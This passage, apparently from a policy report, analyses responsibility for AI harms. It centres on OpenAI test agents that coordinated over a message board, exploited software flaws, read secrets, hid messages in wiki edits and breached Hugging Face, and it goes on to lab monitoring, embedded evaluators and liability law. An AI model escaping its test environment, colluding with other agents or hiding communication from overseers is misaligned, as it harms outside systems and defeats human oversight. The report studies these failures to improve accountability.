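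OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read were from 7 July or later. The review excluded the May sighting, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs. The reviewers therefore checked what the agents had done but not how quickly OpenAI had reacted. The figures of 55 days, 23 days and five and a half hours come from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI has little reason to invent embarrassing delays, but it might not have disclosed every missed warning.

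METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review. The reviewers said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other labs from inviting outsiders had influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their findings.

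Their work was valuable because it gave the public an account of the agents' behaviour that did not come from OpenAI alone. But they investigated by invitation, after the danger had passed, and had no power to order a stop. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

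### Market actors and official inquiries

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on 27 July, six days after OpenAI disclosed its role and before the assessors had arrived at OpenAI. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed the document, which lists measures for companies to take within a week, a month and a quarter. It also warns of unresolved questions about liability and insurance. The guidance could help other companies prepare, but OpenAI did not have to follow it.

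Government involvement began early but produced few visible results. Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement by 16 July. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of 24 August, about five weeks after the company's disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that other state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents.

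On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, published a brief on the incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote its conclusion that stopping this incident gives no assurance that humans can keep control of more capable systems.

The industry body published before the assessors, reversing the order in Percy and d'Avila Garcez's figure, although advice is easier to produce than an investigation. None of these actors helped to stop the agents. But governments can subpoena evidence that OpenAI excluded from the METR and Redwood review, including evidence of who learned of the May sighting and why the information went no further.

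### OpenAI's explanation and its repairs

OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of circumstances. The agents were highly persistent, messages from other agents drew them away from their tasks, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI adds that the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, and that their behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

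This explanation is persuasive. Security teams that find an intruder look for a stolen password or a software flaw, and they had little experience of hundreds of supposedly separate agents working together. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to reduce the safeguards, because it needed to know what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and controls in its public products could make agents far less likely to attack systems outside the test.

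However, novelty is a better excuse for a slow response in May than in late June, because by 27 June OpenAI's responders had found the message board and the route into the wider network. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. Without the prompt, outsiders cannot judge whether clearer limits might have helped, as Anthropic thought they would have in Irregular's tests.

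OpenAI has since introduced monitors that examine the models' written reasoning and their actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run.

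On 19 July this rule would have paused the run by about 13.03 UTC, if the monitors had rated the alert as serious enough. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14.43. OpenAI also claims its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so the better test is how well it detects behaviour nobody has seen before.

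Future models may also make such monitoring harder. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of Astra, its next model, could reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

Faster alarms inside a lab help outsiders only if the lab shares the results, and OpenAI's later record of doing so is mixed. Its warning about the Medicare breach was slow, but its later warning to New South Wales was much quicker. Two outside researchers also discovered that OpenAI's agents had made 15,000 edits to a German wiki to exchange messages. OpenAI already knew about that incident, which dated from May, but had not disclosed it, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. In September the company promised a new framework for reporting such incidents.

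### One case and a claim about most cases

Percy and d'Avila Garcez claim only that labs might react fastest in most cases, so one slow reaction does not refute their claim. It does refute the stronger claim that a lab with full control of a model will necessarily notice and stop dangerous behaviour first. OpenAI had the records, the authority and the means to stop the tests, but a company with none of these contained its part of the attack sooner.

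The case is also unusual in ways that could bias the comparison. No customers could report the agents' behaviour, because the main model was not public. Hugging Face had a skilled security team and could build its own AI tools, whereas a small hospital might have taken much longer to discover an intruder. Quick successes also rarely become public, so the known cases probably make labs look slower than they usually are.

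A proper test would include the alerts that came to nothing. Several labs would have to record when staff first noticed each problem, when they understood it, when they decided what to do and when the measure took effect. Outsiders would need access to a random sample of alerts, including those that on-call staff had dismissed. METR has already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, and adding these four timestamps to each entry would be a good start.

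## Why application developers, deployers and users keep their own duties

Percy and d'Avila Garcez hold that a frontier lab's customers keep duties of their own, but they give little argument for it. Customers may be tempted to leave safety to the lab, because the lab can change a hosted model for all of them at once. Whether customers do keep their own duties depends partly on what it means to hand a duty over, because a company that buys an AI system can hand over several different things.

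### Handing over work, duties and costs

If the hospital in Brown's X-ray example pays the tool's developer to check every month that the tool still finds tumours reliably, it only delegates a task. If the developer skips a check and the tool misses a tumour, the patient can still demand an explanation from the hospital. Some duties do transfer, as when a woman sells her car and the buyer takes over the duty to look after its brakes. But a contract between the hospital and the developer cannot take away the patient's claim on the hospital, because the patient never agreed to it.

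An indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse someone's losses, shifts a cost but does not transfer the duty. Suppose the developer promises to cover any compensation the hospital pays because of the tool, and a court awards a patient £200,000. If the developer can pay only £50,000, the hospital bears the other £150,000. Even if the developer can pay everything, the hospital still has to explain to the patient and to its regulator what went wrong. Insurance works similarly, except that the hospital pays an insurer in advance to take on the cost.

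Norhashim's *Responsibility for AI* reports on a round table in Singapore where participants noted that some model developers indemnify customers against claims that a model infringes intellectual property. Participants also worried that insured companies might manage their risks less carefully.

The forum essay *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* borrows the same distinction between work and accountability from the Cloud Security Alliance. Its most useful example is from banking, where American regulators issued guidance in 2011 that made each bank manage the risk that a quantitative model was wrong, even if an outside vendor had built it. Small banks could do less checking than large ones, but every bank had to do some. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a bank can test a credit model against its own past loans, whereas a hospital has no similar record for most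 of what a language model might write.

### Three premises and a missing one

The argument for separate duties has three premises:

1. Each actor makes choices that only it controls.
2. Each actor knows things about its own setting that the lab does not know.
3. The people whom its choices affect have a claim on it directly.

The three premises don't quite support the conclusion that a lab's duty adds to the actor's own duty rather than replacing it. Someone could accept all three and still think that the claim on the hospital lapses once a lab promises to make its model safe. The argument also needs the premise that a claim on one actor survives when another actor has a duty to prevent the same harm.

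### Choices and the lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have most often dealt with users' choices about AI output in cases about lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the court's rules made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. He also faulted the two for standing by the decisions after the court questioned them. OpenAI had no control over what the lawyers filed, although it could influence how often ChatGPT invented cases.

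The High Court in London reached a similar conclusion in June 2025 in *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, which it heard together. In *Al-Haroun*, a witness statement and other papers cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI tools. The court held that a lawyer cannot leave the accuracy of citations to a client, so the solicitor kept his duty to the court even though he had not done the research himself. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator.

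Outside such cases, "only it controls" is too strong. A lab may revise a model overnight without asking the developers who built on it. According to Norhashim, deployers with few suppliers to choose from may have to accept a contract as offered or go without. An employee whose manager tells her to use a system has not chosen it. Control can also overlap, because a lab can close a customer's account, as Anthropic did to stop the GTG-1002 hackers. The weaker premise, that each actor controls some choices that affect the risk, is true. That gives each actor some duty, but the size of the duty has to vary with the choices it controls.

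### What each actor knows

A lab often does not know how its customers use a model, and the customers often do not know how the model fails. Reed and colleagues add that companies between the lab and these customers adapt the model with only partial knowledge of its uses and failures.

The premise therefore holds, but it can justify excusing the deployer as much as blaming it. A hospital knows that many of its patients have lungs scarred by mining, and the lab doesn't, so the hospital ought to check how the tool performs on them. But the lab may know that its model becomes unreliable with long medical notes. If it doesn't tell the hospital, the hospital is hardly at fault for failing to guard against this.

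Responsibility depends on what an actor could easily find out as well as what it knows. The lawyers could have looked up each decision in a legal database, and access to the model would not have helped them much more. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that carefully monitors its AI system collects evidence that it knew about a fault, while one that hardly looks can plausibly plead ignorance. Deployers, like labs, therefore need a duty to keep monitoring their systems.

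### Whom the customer can complain to

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could claim the reduced fare after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to refund him.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for its chatbot's negligent misrepresentation to a customer. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website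 was accurate and another was not. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision comes from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to consider a supplier's share of the fault. But the case clearly supports the premise about direct claims. Moffatt had dealt with the airline, paid it and relied on its website, and he probably could not have named the chatbot's maker.

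Public bodies have tried the same defence. Reed and colleagues describe how an automated scoring system at the Dutch tax authority marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that it had simply used a model it poorly understood. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that uses such a system takes on responsibility for the results. California law has barred the defence since 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but may still dispute causation or argue that others were at fault.

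Users have weaker duties to other people when their use of AI affects nobody else. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem and keeps it to herself owes other people almost nothing. Her duties grow if she sends a friend the chatbot's medical advice or uses the chatbot to screen tenants.

### Why one duty does not cancel another

When several parties have duties, relying only on the most capable one can allow harm that the others would have prevented. Suppose an AI tool would miss 100 tumours a year without any checks. The developer's tests and repairs prevent 90 of these misses, and a radiologist's second look catches 8 of the remaining 10, leaving two patients with an undetected tumour. If the hospital drops the second look because the developer tests the tool, that number rises to ten.

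The benefit depends on the two checks catching different mistakes. If the radiologist overlooks the same faint tumours as the tool, her check adds little. Likewise, if 1,000 hospitals each reran the lab's general tests, they would spend a great deal and learn almost nothing. They should be able to rely on those tests and examine what is particular to them, such as their patients, scanners and staff.

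In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court extended a duty in the opposite direction, from the deployer to its supplier. Workday sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that the software discriminated against him. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

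Workday replied that employers, not Workday, made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the software recommended some applicants and rejected others, which would go beyond mechanically applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary permission for a collective action on age discrimination, which rejected applicants aged 40 and over could join. By the summer of 2025, no court had ruled on whether the software discriminated.

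The agency ruling makes it harder for a supplier to avoid responsibility by blaming its customers. The customers remain responsible too, since an employer that appoints an agent still answers for its own hiring. By delegating to the supplier, the employers may therefore have made it responsible alongside them.

### Non-delegable duties in tort

People who delegate a task do not always keep the legal duty attached to it. Under tort law, which governs compensation for wrongs, someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence if she chose the contractor with care. In *Phillips v Britannia Hygienic Laundry* (1923), for example, an axle broke on a laundry's lorry after a garage had repaired it badly, and the English court held that the laundry was not liable.

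California's Supreme Court decided otherwise in *Maloney v. Rath* (1968). A driver's brakes failed about three months after a mechanic had overhauled them negligently, and she hit another car. She had no reason to suspect a fault, but the court held her liable because her duty to maintain the brakes was "non-delegable", meaning that hiring a mechanic did not remove her liability to the other driver. These cases resemble Duff's example of the driver whose steering failed, and they show that legal systems can differ on whether delegation is a defence.

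English law does recognise some non-delegable duties. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury in a school swimming lesson that an outside contractor had provided. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority's duty was non-delegable, so it would have to answer for the contractor's negligence. Lord Sumption set out five features that typically mark such cases:

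- The injured person is especially vulnerable or dependent, as pupils and patients are.
- An existing relationship puts her in the defendant's care and gives it a positive duty to protect her.
- She has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or uses somebody else.
- The defendant has handed over something that is integral to that duty.
- The contractor was negligent in that very task.

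A hospital that leaves the reading of X-rays to an outside firm and its AI tool could fit this description, but a shop whose chatbot misstates its opening hours would not. The doctrine also requires negligence. If the tool misses a tumour and no reasonable supplier could have prevented the error, there is no negligence for the hospital to answer for, and the patient would need another legal basis for compensation.

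### Articles 25 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for deployers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and medical triage. The Act calls the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market the "provider". In this report's terms, the provider is often an application developer, but it can also be a lab.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, which gives the provision as originally adopted, requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that even correct use creates a serious risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

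Several of these duties depend on what the deployer can control. It must ensure that input data are relevant and representative, but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control" over the data. It must keep logs only if they are under its control, so a hospital that cannot see a lab's logs has no duty to store them.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider, with a provider's heavier duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. A firm could do the last of these by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider then stops being the provider of that system.

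Even so, the original provider keeps a duty to help. After the amendments of July 2026, it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But this duty does not apply if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company could therefore avoid the duty by prohibiting this in its terms, even if it expects some customers to do it anyway.

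A separate paragraph of Article 25 partly fills the gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model or component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines. A written agreement can cover a known supplier, but it helps less when a deployer's agent picks a new tool while running.

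Articles 25 and 26 do not bind companies yet because the EU postponed the start of the part of the Act that contains them, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets out. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Until then, deployers' duties come mostly from other law, including data protection, employment law and tort.

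### Product liability and the limits of contracts

The EU's revised product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), start earlier. They cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and expressly include software. An injured person need not prove negligence, but must generally prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can presume either point if it is likely to be true and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

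Suppose an application developer builds a home health adviser on a lab's model, and a defect in the model leads the adviser to recommend a dangerous dose. The developer is liable as the maker of the product, and the lab can also be liable as the maker of a defective component. The patient may claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. The lab is not liable if the defect came from the developer's design or instructions.

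The directive can also hold developers responsible after a sale if they can still update their software. A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect arose after the product went on sale, but it loses that defence if the defect comes from a software update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within its control.

Contracts between companies cannot reduce what they owe the injured person. A developer and a lab may agree that one will indemnify the other, but Article 15 of the directive makes any exclusion of liability towards the victim ineffective. The directive also allows a larger manufacturer to agree in advance not to recover the money from a small software firm that supplied the faulty component, but that agreement does not affect the victim's claim.

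However, the directive leaves large gaps. A hospital that only uses a product generally isn't liable under it, so a patient who blames the hospital has to rely on national law. The rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data, so they would not compensate Moffatt for his fare or Mobley for a lost job opportunity.

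### The moral crumple zone

People who use a system often cannot inspect it. According to Reed and colleagues, a deployer may not know of a risk in the AI it uses because the supplier keeps the information confidential, because the supplier does not know about the risk either, or because the risk comes from a combination of technologies that nobody examined together. They conclude that existing regulation can make deployers liable for risks that they can neither understand nor control. Saying that a small clinic "keeps its duties" would then mean making it pay for a lab's mistakes.

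The problem is even worse for individuals. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator protects the technological system instead, by taking the blame, as the nearest human, for a failure over which she had limited control.

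In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. American investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of drivers who had become complacent. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever its own system was driving.

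Vasquez could have watched the road and braked, so her conviction can be fair, but it leaves out most of the explanation for the crash. Uber had designed a job that consisted of waiting for rare failures, which people do badly, and it had removed a device that might have made up for her inattention.

The therapist whom Percy and d'Avila Garcez imagine has less power than Vasquez. If she supervises 40 conversations and each chatbot sends a message every two minutes, she receives 20 messages a minute and has 3 seconds for each. She cannot read them, so she relies on alerts. If a dangerous message matches nothing on the list of warning signs, she gets no alert and may never know about it. Percy and d'Avila Garcez compare searching for errors in fluent AI text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photo.

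### Matching duties to knowledge and power

The objection defeats any rule that makes deployers or supervisors answer for everything an AI system does, but not duties that depend on what a person could reasonably know and do. The therapist should respond carefully to the alerts she gets and say when she has too many conversations to supervise. The company that employs her must answer for the list of warning signs and for her workload, because it chose both.

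| Actor | What it can know | What it can do | What it should answer for | What nobody should expect of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application developer | The product's purpose, the tools it connects to, complaints | Limit permissions, test the whole product, change models | Its integration and its warnings to customers | Finding every hidden ability in the lab's model |
| Deployer | Its own patients, staff and procedures | Choose the task, test locally, arrange supervision, stop use | The decision to use the system, and the conditions of use | Inspecting the model's parameters |
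| Employee in charge of a system | The cases and alerts she has time to examine | Intervene within her authority, report overload | Carelessness in what she could really do | Catching errors she never sees |
| Private user | Her own aims, obvious errors, clear warnings | Check important answers, refrain from harming others | Deliberate misuse and careless reliance that hurts others | Understanding the model or a long contract |

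These duties can overlap. If a developer gives an agent access to all of a clinic's records and the clinic never asks why the agent needs them, both have been careless. Reed and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is insufficient, and that companies should restrict in advance what the agent can do. A clinic can often do this without understanding the model, for example by denying the agent permission to send messages or delete files.

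A duty also needs a standard. Where no agreed measure exists, Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Courts are familiar with this standard, and it keeps customers from being worse off when a firm replaces staff with software. But average performance can hide unusual failures. A system that makes half as many mistakes as a nurse may still make some that no nurse would, and colleagues who are used to nurses' mistakes may not catch them.

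Reed and colleagues give primary responsibility to a regulated deployer, such as a bank, because it governs the service in which the AI acts. They insist that holding suppliers responsible as well should not reduce the bank's own responsibility. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, paid for the research. It would benefit from the emphasis on deployers, but hardly from the proposal to extend regulation to suppliers.

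The two halves of their position are compatible if we separate who responds to a complaint first from who finally pays. A bank's customer should be able to complain to her bank without first tracing a fault through five companies. The bank can then seek information and money from its suppliers. How much each company should finally pay is a question of efficient liability, but the bank needs a way to make its suppliers cooperate.

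British financial regulation requires banks that outsource important functions to ensure that their suppliers disclose significant problems, cooperate with the regulator and give auditors access. According to Reed and colleagues, this led suppliers to offer contract terms designed for financial companies. Norhashim similarly reports that banks, which answer directly for failures and biases in their AI systems, negotiate specific terms with developers. A village clinic lacks this bargaining power, so either it should answer for less than a bank does, or legislators should require suppliers to give it the information a bank could demand.

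### From the lab to the user

Labs can also try to pass responsibility downstream through their terms of service, which typically prohibit harmful uses and tell users not to rely on the answers. Some of these rules are justified. The GTG-1002 group, for example, would have little basis for blaming Anthropic for failing to stop its deliberate misuse. Percy and d'Avila Garcez want users to answer for such misuse, but they also criticise terms that people rarely read, that change constantly and that companies seldom enforce.

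The misuse defence became prominent in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. In its November reply, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that, to the extent the death had a "cause", his misuse and unauthorised or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT had contributed. It cited terms that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years. At the end of 2025 the court had not ruled on the defence.

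OpenAI's points about causation deserve serious consideration, because the messages selected for a lawsuit can mislead and suicide rarely has a single cause. Its argument from the terms of service is weaker. Users owe it to OpenAI to follow those terms, so a breach does not show that the user wronged anyone else or settle what OpenAI owed him. He was the person at risk, unlike a hacker who uses a model to attack strangers. California also lets minors withdraw from most contracts.

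Much depends on whether OpenAI could foresee this kind of use. A clause that forbids discussing self-harm is unlikely to stop people in despair. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate came after Adam Raine's death, so it can't prove what the company knew before, but it suggests that such use happens regularly and that a provider should plan for it. OpenAI also had tools that a teenager lacked, including ways to detect such conversations and change how the model responded.

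European law gives users and providers separate duties for at least one kind of harm. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains the new ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material. A user breaks the ban by using a system to make such material, including by getting around its safeguards. A provider breaks it by marketing a system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material without reasonable safeguards against misuse. The provider's failure does not excuse the user, nor does the user's misuse automatically excuse the provider. However, someone who uses a poorly protected system to make lawful pictures does not break the ban, since she did not choose the system's safeguards.

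The European product liability rules would also allow a limited misuse defence. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault helped cause the damage. The court would have to judge what that person actually did, because the provider could not exclude its liability in its terms of service.

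## What assessors, market actors and governments answer for

According to the argument from independence, a duty to check a company cannot pass to that company, because the company would then be checking itself. A regulator whose job is to find out whether a frontier lab's claims about its model are true therefore cannot let the lab decide. A hospital, by contrast, can pay the developer of its X-ray tool to test the tool every month, provided the hospital still answers for the result.

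The duties of developers and deployers vary with what they know and control, but an auditor cannot let the lab judge for her, even if she knows far less than the lab and works far more slowly. With those limits, she can only do the job badly or admit that she cannot do it.

### Using a lab's evidence without adopting its verdict

Regulators can still use a lab's own tests under this argument, and a ban would be impractical. Drug regulators, for example, rely on trials that manufacturers run, but they analyse the results themselves and may reach a different conclusion.

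Suppose 100 models are dangerous and the labs miss 20 of them, 12 because they misread the results of the right test and 8 because they never ran it. A regulator that adopts the labs' verdicts will miss all 20 too. If it reads the results itself, it can find up to 12. It can find the other 8 only by running its own tests or requiring the labs to run more.

Evidence from the company can also be wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft before two crashes killed 346 people. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that, according to Boeing's safety analysis, a new flight-control system could move the tail by 0.6 degrees, but the finished system could move it by 2.5 degrees. Some of the regulator's engineers did not know about the change, and they could not have found it by reading the analysis more carefully, because the analysis did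 not describe the finished system.

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how an assessor can use a lab's evidence and still disagree with the lab. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic claimed that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it accepted that the true figure might exceed 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the private figures.

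In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could reach the second conclusion only because it had seen the private figures and did not have to accept Anthropic's reading of them.

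### Who can detect, challenge, stop and reverse

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test of whether somebody really controls an AI system. That person must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse the decision. They must also have something to lose if they fail to act.

The last condition matters because an official with every power may still find it safer to do nothing. Suppose she would lose 10 points of reputation by blocking a model and 100 by approving a dangerous one. If the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, her expected loss from approving it is only 2 points, so she approves it. She would make the same choice if the public harm were a thousand times greater, as long as her own loss stayed the same.

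The table applies the test to five bodies outside a lab's management. An embedded evaluator is an assessor who works inside a lab with access similar to an employee's.

| Body | Detect | Challenge | Stop | Reverse | What it could lose by not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | Sees internal systems and staff, within agreed limits | Publishes findings, subject to redactions | No | No | Its reputation |
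| Insurer | Sees claims and clients' answers to its questions | Raises the price or refuses cover | Only its own cover | No | Money, if it has insured the loss |
| Investor | Sees accounts, and sometimes board papers | Votes, questions directors, withholds money | Rarely, and seldom alone | Can sometimes replace directors | Money, although delay also costs money |
| Employee | Sees her own part of the work | Objects internally or warns outsiders | Can refuse to do her own work | No | Little, and speaking out may cost her job |
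| European Commission | Demands documents and evaluates models | Opens proceedings and imposes fines | Yes, for models on the EU market | Can order a recall | Its credibility |

Bodies that each have only some of these powers can combine them. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found the weakness in Fable 5, and the US government then forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

### Assessors inside the labs

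Until recently, outside assessors often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is testing AI models, so it has an interest in wider access, but its argument is consistent with OpenAI's own account of agents misbehaving during training.

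In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. By 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

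OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo, will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

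METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI bases the assessors' access on what each evaluation needs, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that this falls short of Altman's promise.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows how much redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment that took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about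 twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on the grounds that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a good reason for secrecy if faster progress is itself the danger, but secrecy leaves the public to accept METR's verdict without most of the evidence. A second assessor with the same access could check METR's analysis without revealing Anthropic's methods to competitors.

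Deeper access also makes an assessor's own security more important. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

None of these arrangements gives an assessor the power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an embedded team halt a few actions from a published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. A contract could grant this power before any law did. But they concede that a lab could withdraw from the contract when a stop would harm it most, so they want legislation eventually.

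Assessors can still influence a lab by questioning its claims. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version along the lines described in METR's updated review. Such a revision is easier to obtain than a delay in training.

### Who pays assessors and what they risk

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for evaluators, and rules out their holding shares in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic will, however, pay Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for its evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter from evaluators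 who oppose embedded evaluators having other significant business ties to labs.

Accenture could survive the loss of one client, so the payment need not corrupt its judgement. The joint business is a greater concern, because the people who run it will want to keep Anthropic satisfied. A possible takeover creates a similar problem. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

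Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating labs pay into a common fund that an independent body manages, so that no lab could punish an assessor by cutting its fee. The labs would also need to give up the choice of assessor, because a company that can choose will tend to avoid the strictest one. Even then, an assessor's staff might soften their criticism if they hoped to work for the lab later.

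An assessor could also have to pay damages to someone harmed by relying on its careless opinion, but the law often limits this liability. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Caparo had relied on a company's audited accounts when buying its shares. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care as an investor, because the audit was meant to help existing shareholders supervise the management.

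Courts have sometimes been stricter with certifiers of products. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier does not usually have to make surprise visits or inspect devices, but must act on evidence that a device may break the rules. It left compensation to national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent.

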